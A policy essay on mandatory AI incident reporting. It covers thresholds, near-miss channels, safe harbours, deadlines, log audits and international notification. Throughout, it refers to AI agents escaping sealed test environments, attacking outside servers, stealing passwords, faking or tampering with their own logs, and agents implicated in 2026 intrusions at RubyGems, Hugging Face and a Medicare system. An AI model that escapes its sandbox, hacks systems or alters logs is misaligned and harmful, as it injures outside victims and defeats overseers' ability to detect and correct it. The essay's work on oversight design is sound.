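The coders agree on 28 + 16 + 28 = 72 cases, so *p* is 0.72. Each coder used the three labels for 40, 30 and 30 percent of the cases, so they would agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.58.

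The table is more useful than the single figure because it shows that 24 of the 28 disagreements are between near misses and no-harm incidents. Merging these two categories would raise *p* to 0.96, *c* to 0.58 and kappa to about 0.90, but it would discard a useful distinction. A better solution is to ask coders how far the event got, and to test that question on new cases, since the coders will remember the old ones.

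The test should deliberately include difficult cases, because a random sample from a public archive would contain few near misses, which seldom make the news. The coders should be the volunteers who will do the work, not the people who wrote the definitions. A hundred cases are barely enough. With the figures above, the 95 percent margin of error for kappa is about ±0.13 with 100 cases and would be about ±0.30 with 20.

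Kappa needs a fixed list of cases, so it cannot test the rule for counting incidents. To test that rule, the database's staff could give coders the same 50 press articles and ask how many incidents they describe. If one coder counts 12 and another counts 31, the rule is not ready, even if the coders agree well on categories.

CSET's annotators repeatedly revised their definitions and examples, which reduced but did not eliminate their disagreements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* attributes the disagreements partly to differences in the annotators' cultures and personal experience, and notes that intangible harm is especially hard to establish. Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model with a panel of people on two sets of questions. The model disagreed with the panelists no more than they disagreed with one another, but the researchers consider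 the test too small to show that the model is equivalent to the panel.

Coders can also agree perfectly on how to classify an unrepresentative set of records. Abraham and colleagues used kappa to compare the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. They applied the same rules to both sources to decide, month by month, whether the problem was rare, growing or under control. The results matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.06. California received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

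## Where should mandatory AI incident reporting begin?

Mandatory reporting should probably begin when an AI agent reaches an outside person or system without permission, even if it harms nobody. Developers should also have to report cases where only luck or the last safeguard stopped an agent, but to a body that cannot punish developers. These rules would apply well before the grave harm that most current laws require for a report, without making developers report every blocked attempt. No AI law has tested this combination, so the argument for it relies on evidence from other industries and simple arithmetic.

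### Possible reporting thresholds

Suppose one developer's agents cross a boundary 2,000 times in a year. A crossing is any attempt to do something the task doesn't allow, such as opening an internet connection from a sealed test environment. Ordinary controls stop 1,900 crossings early, while other safeguards remain. The last safeguard or luck stops another 80. Eighteen reach an outside person or system without doing harm, and two do serious harm. The authority spends 20 hours on each report.

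| Developers must report | Reports a year | Hours of review | What the authority can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm only | 2 | 40 | How the worst cases happened |
| Anything that reached an outsider | 20 | 400 | Also how agents get out |
| Anything that only the last safeguard or luck stopped, as well | 100 | 2,000 | Also how often the last safeguard works |
| Every crossing | 2,000 | 40,000 | Also how often agents try |

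Two reports a year are too few to show whether agents are becoming more dangerous. If serious harms happen independently at an average of two a year, about one year in seven will have none (*e*^−2 ≈ 0.14) and about one in seven will have four or more, even if the underlying rate stays the same. With an average of 20 events a year, the chance of 40 or more is below 1 in 10,000, so the authority could take such a jump seriously. Real counts would vary more because one defect can cause a burst of crossings.

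Including near misses stopped at the last moment would also help the authority see whether the last safeguard is weakening. In the example, that safeguard stopped 80 of the 100 agents that reached it. If it stopped only 60 of 100 the next year, 40 agents would reach outsiders instead of 20. An authority that heard only about those 40 could not tell whether the safeguard had weakened or agents had tried more often. This use is a better argument for the rule than the general theory that collecting near misses improves safety, because there is little evidence that it has done so in hospitals. Handling the 80 extra reports would also take less than one analyst's working year.

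The rule needs to define "last safeguard" carefully. A developer with only one filter would have to report all 2,000 crossings, because that filter is always the last safeguard. This gives developers a reason to add safeguards, but also to describe one filter as three. The rule should therefore count only safeguards that can fail separately, so two filters that miss the same cases would count as one. Luck is easier to recognise, as when an agent steals a password that expired the day before.

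A rule that makes incidents reportable once they reach outsiders doesn't suit chatbots, because every answer they give reaches someone. For harmful advice, the duty to report could begin when one person is seriously harmed, or when a defect has misled more than a set number of users.

Lawmakers could also name some events that developers must always report, as US health care does with wrong-site surgery. Good candidates are the theft of a model's weights and an agent's tampering with its own logs, because both are fairly easy to recognise and are warning signs even if they cause no harm. If 10 of the 1,900 crossings stopped early involved log tampering, the list would raise the total from 100 to 110 reports. Such a list would work better alongside a general rule than in place of one, because lawmakers can't list failures that nobody has foreseen.

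By contrast, a rule based on novelty would add few reports. Suppose the 1,900 crossings used 25 methods, three of them new to the developer. Reporting each new method once would add three reports, which might be the most useful of the year. But a developer knows only its own history, and an authority would struggle to prove that the developer had wrongly judged a method to be familiar. A more practical test is whether the developer changed a safeguard because of the event. Even so, novelty is better suited to a reporting channel meant for learning than to a duty enforced by fines.

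### Exceptions, and events during testing

Companies tend to exploit gaps in a reporting duty. Wei and Heim describe a case in which the road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects US carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed, sent misleading answers, and argued that problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

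Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from cybersecurity reporting, and companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite.

An exemption for AI testing could create a larger loophole, since some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final copy of the White House's framework for advanced models, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

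Researchers still need to be able to provoke bad behaviour without filing a report each time. An exemption for tests could depend on where the event happened instead of what the test was for. If researchers encourage an agent to attack a mock server, they would not have to report what it does there. If the agent gets out and attacks a real server, they should have to report it, whatever the purpose of the test. California's exception for deception depends on what an evaluation was designed to elicit, which leaves more room for argument.

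Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent testing failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and doubts that the models outsmarted anyone. This is a good reason to report the failures, because other developers can check their own test environments for a misconfigured server much faster than they can change how a model behaves. Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system. A reporting duty should apply before anyone has decided whether the model or the environment was to blame, because an investigation has to determine that.

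### Two channels

The victims of the 20 events that reached outsiders deserve an explanation and perhaps compensation. Reports of the 80 late near misses are useful mainly if engineers are candid in them. To serve both needs, a regulator could receive a narrow set of compulsory reports while a separate body collects a wider set in confidence.

| | Accountability channel | Learning channel |
|---|---|---|
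| What developers must report | The 20 events that reached outsiders, and events on the fixed list | The 80 events that only the last safeguard or luck stopped |
| What others may report | Harm to users or the public | Hazards, new methods and odd behaviour |
| Who receives the reports | A regulator | A body that cannot punish |
| Can a report lead to a penalty? | Yes | No, but knowingly failing to file can |
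| What the public sees | A short notice that names the developer | Lessons, without details that identify the developer |

Wei and Heim's nine case studies give this division some support. They cover nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Regulators generally run the mandatory systems, which mostly cover serious harm, while agencies without regulatory powers generally run the systems meant for learning.

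Compulsory reporting may also reduce harm directly. The study on data breaches found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general. Wei and Heim suggest that the requirement may have deterred unsafe practices. If so, the benefit came from accountability and would probably shrink if reports had no consequences.

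Protected channels have a mixed record. NASA's confidential system for aviation has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one, also run by NASA, but legal protection and a neutral host were not enough to get most railway companies to join. Only 23 of 800 US companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they considered it ineffective.

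AI developers may resemble railways more than airlines. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but they hardly exist in the AI industry. This difference from aviation is the main reason to make the 80 reports compulsory rather than voluntary. Denmark's health service already requires reports and protects their contents.

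CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports from organisations with reports from the public. Public reports would help because outsiders discovered several of the 2026 incidents first. But few people report problems to a government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a public authority 10 percent. The company that sells a chatbot will therefore hear about many problems before the company that trained its model does, and it should have to pass them on.

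In the United States, NIST could plausibly run the learning channel. It develops standards and does not regulate AI developers, and bills in Congress have proposed that it establish or explore a voluntary reporting system. CISA is a less obvious choice because it is also responsible for mandatory cyber incident reports.

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of which would fit this design. Besides covering near misses and events before release, it recommends:

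- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner
- rules on which data developers must preserve
- a trial of legal protection for candid, early reports
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons.

Being able to trace AI agents would have helped RubyGems find out whom to ask about the attack on it. Independent investigations would fill a gap in the EU's rules, which GovAI notes do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

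However, investigations could undermine the learning channel if developers expected a confidential report to lead to a critical public report. The United States reduces this conflict in aviation by assigning investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory authority. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident. A body investigating AI incidents could work the same way and publish its findings without giving the developer's original report to a regulator.

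### Should a report protect the company that files it?

A safe harbour spares a company some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $20 million in fines and damages if it became known, and there is a 50 percent chance that it will become known anyway. The penalty for failing to report is $1 million, the maximum in California. A developer that reports the incident pays $20 million. One that stays silent pays, on average,

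0.5 × ($20 million + $1 million) = $10.5 million.

Staying silent is much cheaper than reporting. A government could make reporting the cheaper choice by raising the penalty for silence above $20 million, reducing a reporter's liability by more than 47.5 percent, or raising the chance of discovery above about 95 percent. It could also combine milder measures. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, silence would cost an average of $16.8 million, and reducing the reporter's liability by just over 16 percent would be enough.

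Companies also care about their reputations, and some would report regardless of the consequences. But the example shows why protection has to be considered together with penalties and detection. A government that rarely discovers hidden incidents has to offer a lot of protection to companies that report.

In November 2026 the White House began to favour protection for a different group, providers of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that members of the Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage these providers to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Separately, Emil Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

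The task force then recommended at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies newsletter summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that on 7 December the administration told agencies to review their policies and encourage companies to share more cybersecurity information. These measures mainly concern companies that suffer attacks, and it is unclear whether they cover a developer whose own agent carried one out. Stan reports that the task force had taken a harsher tone with developers in October.

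It may make sense to treat victims and developers differently. Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed intrusions before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' involvement. If more victims report what they see, an authority can ask developers to search their logs for matching activity. This makes discovery more likely, and so makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent, without offering the developer any leniency.

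Federal agencies can relax their own enforcement, but victims and states can still sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more durable protection when they share information about cyber threats. It was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend its liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Even if Congress renews it, a law about cyber threats would probably not protect a report about an AI agent that sent a false tip to the police.

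Others want more liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If this doubled the cost of the incident in the example to $40 million, hiding it would cost an average of $20.5 million, and the cost gap between reporting and hiding it would roughly double. But higher liability also gives developers a stronger reason to prevent hacking, so a law that increased reporting by reducing what incidents cost developers could easily leave the public worse off.

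The privacy group EPIC makes a related objection in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. It opposes a Senate bill that would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to take action against them, just as AI is helping people find security flaws faster. The bill does not concern AI incident reports, but a broad safe harbour for AI developers would raise the same problem.

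The dispute is easier to settle if the law treats the report separately from the event. The narrowest safe harbour would keep only the report itself out of court. A patient injured by an AI agent could still obtain the agent's logs, just as patients can obtain their charts from US hospitals. A wider safe harbour would also reduce regulators' fines. The widest would bar lawsuits as well, in effect denying victims compensation so that the authority could get information. If a report cancelled all liability, a developer could file one within hours of a breach and prevent a state like California from suing over it.

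The narrow protection seems right for the learning channel. In the accountability channel, a regulator could reduce fines for developers that report early and tell the people affected. The regulator should still be free to investigate an event using logs and witnesses, even if the developer has filed a protected account of it.

Employees need separate protection because safe harbours address a company's fear of lawsuits, while an engineer may be more afraid of losing their job. Removing names from reports may not be enough, because Wei and Heim found that people can still fear being identified even in anonymous systems. In a small team, the details of an incident can identify whoever reported it.

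### How soon must a developer report?

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first decide what they will do with a report, then base the deadline and questions on that. The time limits suggested below follow this principle.

| Purpose | Who needs the report | Possible time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop harm that is still going on | The people or organisations affected, and the regulator | 24 hours |
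| Warn developers who may have the same weakness | The learning body | 72 hours |
| Decide whether to investigate an event that is over | The regulator | 72 hours if it did serious harm, otherwise 15 days |
| Explain the causes | Whoever received the first report | 90 days |

More severe incidents should have shorter reporting deadlines, but urgency doesn't depend on severity alone. A break-in that has caused no harm but is still going on may need a faster warning than a death whose cause the developer has already removed. EU rules partly reflect this by setting a shorter deadline for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure than for a death.

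In cybersecurity, a US rule that CISA expected to finalise by September 2026 gives critical infrastructure providers 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Healey calls an Indian rule that allows only six hours especially onerous. Six hours is seldom enough time to explain what an AI agent did, though it may be enough to warn a victim.

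A duty to report in phases allows for both speed and accuracy. Wei and Heim suggest that developers could report severe incidents shortly after discovery and add details later. The first report might contain only the time, the system affected and whether the danger has passed. Developers should be able to correct honest mistakes without penalty, or their lawyers will delay the first report until everything in it is certain.

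The reporting period should start when staff have good reason to suspect an incident. If it starts only when they confirm one, a long internal investigation postpones the deadline. OpenAI's month of silence after it discovered the Medicare breach illustrates the risk.

### Routine events and log audits

For the 1,900 crossings that ordinary controls stopped early, developers could send quarterly totals, along with the number of agent runs and which safeguard stopped the crossings. Suppose the 2,000 crossings happened in 1 million runs, and the next year the developer has 3,000 crossings in 3 million runs. The total has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per 1,000 runs. Individual reports without the number of runs could have suggested that the rate was rising.

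Incident totals depend on how well the developer monitors its systems, so someone has to measure the capture rate, the share of incidents that the developer reports. An auditor could search a sample of logs for incidents and check how many of them the developer had reported. A purely random sample would contain too few incidents to be useful. With 100 reportable events in 1 million runs, a sample of 5,000 runs would contain 0.5 events on average.

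It would be better to sample from runs that are likely to contain reportable events. Suppose software flags 20,000 runs for unexpected network traffic, and these contain 90 of the 100 reportable events. A random sample of 4,000 flagged runs would contain about 18 events. If the developer had reported 9 of them, the estimated capture rate would be 50 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The auditor could not distinguish a rate of 50 percent from one of 60, but could be confident that it was not 90. Reviewing the sample at five minutes a run would take about 330 hours.

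The estimate applies only to runs with unexpected traffic. The other ten reportable events produced no such traffic, and the developer may have missed most of them. Auditors could also stage some crossings without telling the monitoring team and count how many the team notices. Because agents have faked activity logs, developers should keep copies of the logs where agents cannot change them. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would make this easier to enforce.

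Reporting systems in some fields can capture most incidents. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, compared with less than 15 percent of harmful incidents in most hospital studies. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent that others had also filed.

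A bird strike is probably easier to recognise than a wrong dose, which must explain much of the difference. Several people can also notice the same strike independently. Developers could similarly draw on independent observers by comparing their own records with those of cloud providers, customers and the organisations that AI agents contacted.

### When one country should tell another

An agent can run in one country, be the responsibility of a developer in a second, and break into a computer in a third. Under current reporting duties, authorities in the first two countries may learn of the break-in while nobody in the third does, as the Medicare breach suggests. Regulators therefore need rules for passing reports to other countries.

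Three circumstances seem to justify notifying other countries about an incident. The clearest is when the agent reached a person or system abroad, in which case that country should be told as quickly as a domestic victim would be. Another is when people elsewhere use the same model or tool and the weakness is still open. The hardest to detect is when moderate incidents in several countries share a cause, because no single incident looks alarming.

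A single severity score would miss some important cases. If only incidents scoring at least 4 out of 5 were escalated beyond the national level, both the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots that Gomez and colleagues graded would have been excluded. The number of people affected and the number of countries involved should count separately from severity.

A report that US courts could not use might also lose its protection once it is shared with a foreign regulator that can impose fines. Until governments agree to honour one another's protections, they could share the facts needed to stop the danger and withhold the developer's analysis. Countries already share reporting arrangements for nuclear power through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

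### Burden and secrecy

Developers can reasonably object that they will have to report the same event several times. US cybersecurity illustrates this risk. Healey cites a federal count of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, 13 different forms and 10 websites. Only three of the agencies accept another agency's form. The White House task force has called for clearer and less duplicative requirements, according to Newsroom America.

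A shared form and a single place to send it would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center receives reports of events as different as railway accidents and chemical spills, then passes each to the right agency. An AI equivalent could send one report to the regulator, the learning body and foreign authorities, leaving out anything a recipient has no right to see.

The remaining burden would be modest for a large developer. If each of the 100 reports in the example took 40 hours to prepare, a company that runs a million agent tasks a year would spend 4,000 hours on them, or about two employees' full-time work. A developer with similar agents and 10,000 tasks would file about one report a year. The number of reports could be much higher at first, when developers are still discovering weaknesses, so it would make sense to start with the events that reached outsiders and add the late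 near misses after a year.

Developers also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. An account of how an agent escaped usually requires little information about the model's training. When the training is part of the cause, investigators can keep those details confidential, and public notices can omit a weakness until its owner has fixed it. Secrecy beyond that is harder to defend. The Trump administration kept its AI framework from the public, and Axios reports that officials at the August meeting would not let companies scan or photograph it.

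Regulators also have reasons to be reluctant, since more reports mean more work and an authority that did nothing about a warning will share the blame if the next incident is worse. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on them. Sending near-miss reports to a separate learning body reduces this temptation. A regulator may also object that confidentiality could stop the learning body from warning people about a known danger. The law should let that body disclose whatever is necessary to prevent imminent harm, even if doing so identifies the developer.

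Published totals could also make the developers that search hardest for events look less safe. Suppose one developer reports 50 events with a capture rate of 90 percent, and another reports 20 with a capture rate of 25 percent. The first had about 56 events (50 / 0.9) and the second about 80 (20 / 0.25). A regulator should therefore publish the audited capture rate, with its margin of error, beside each total.
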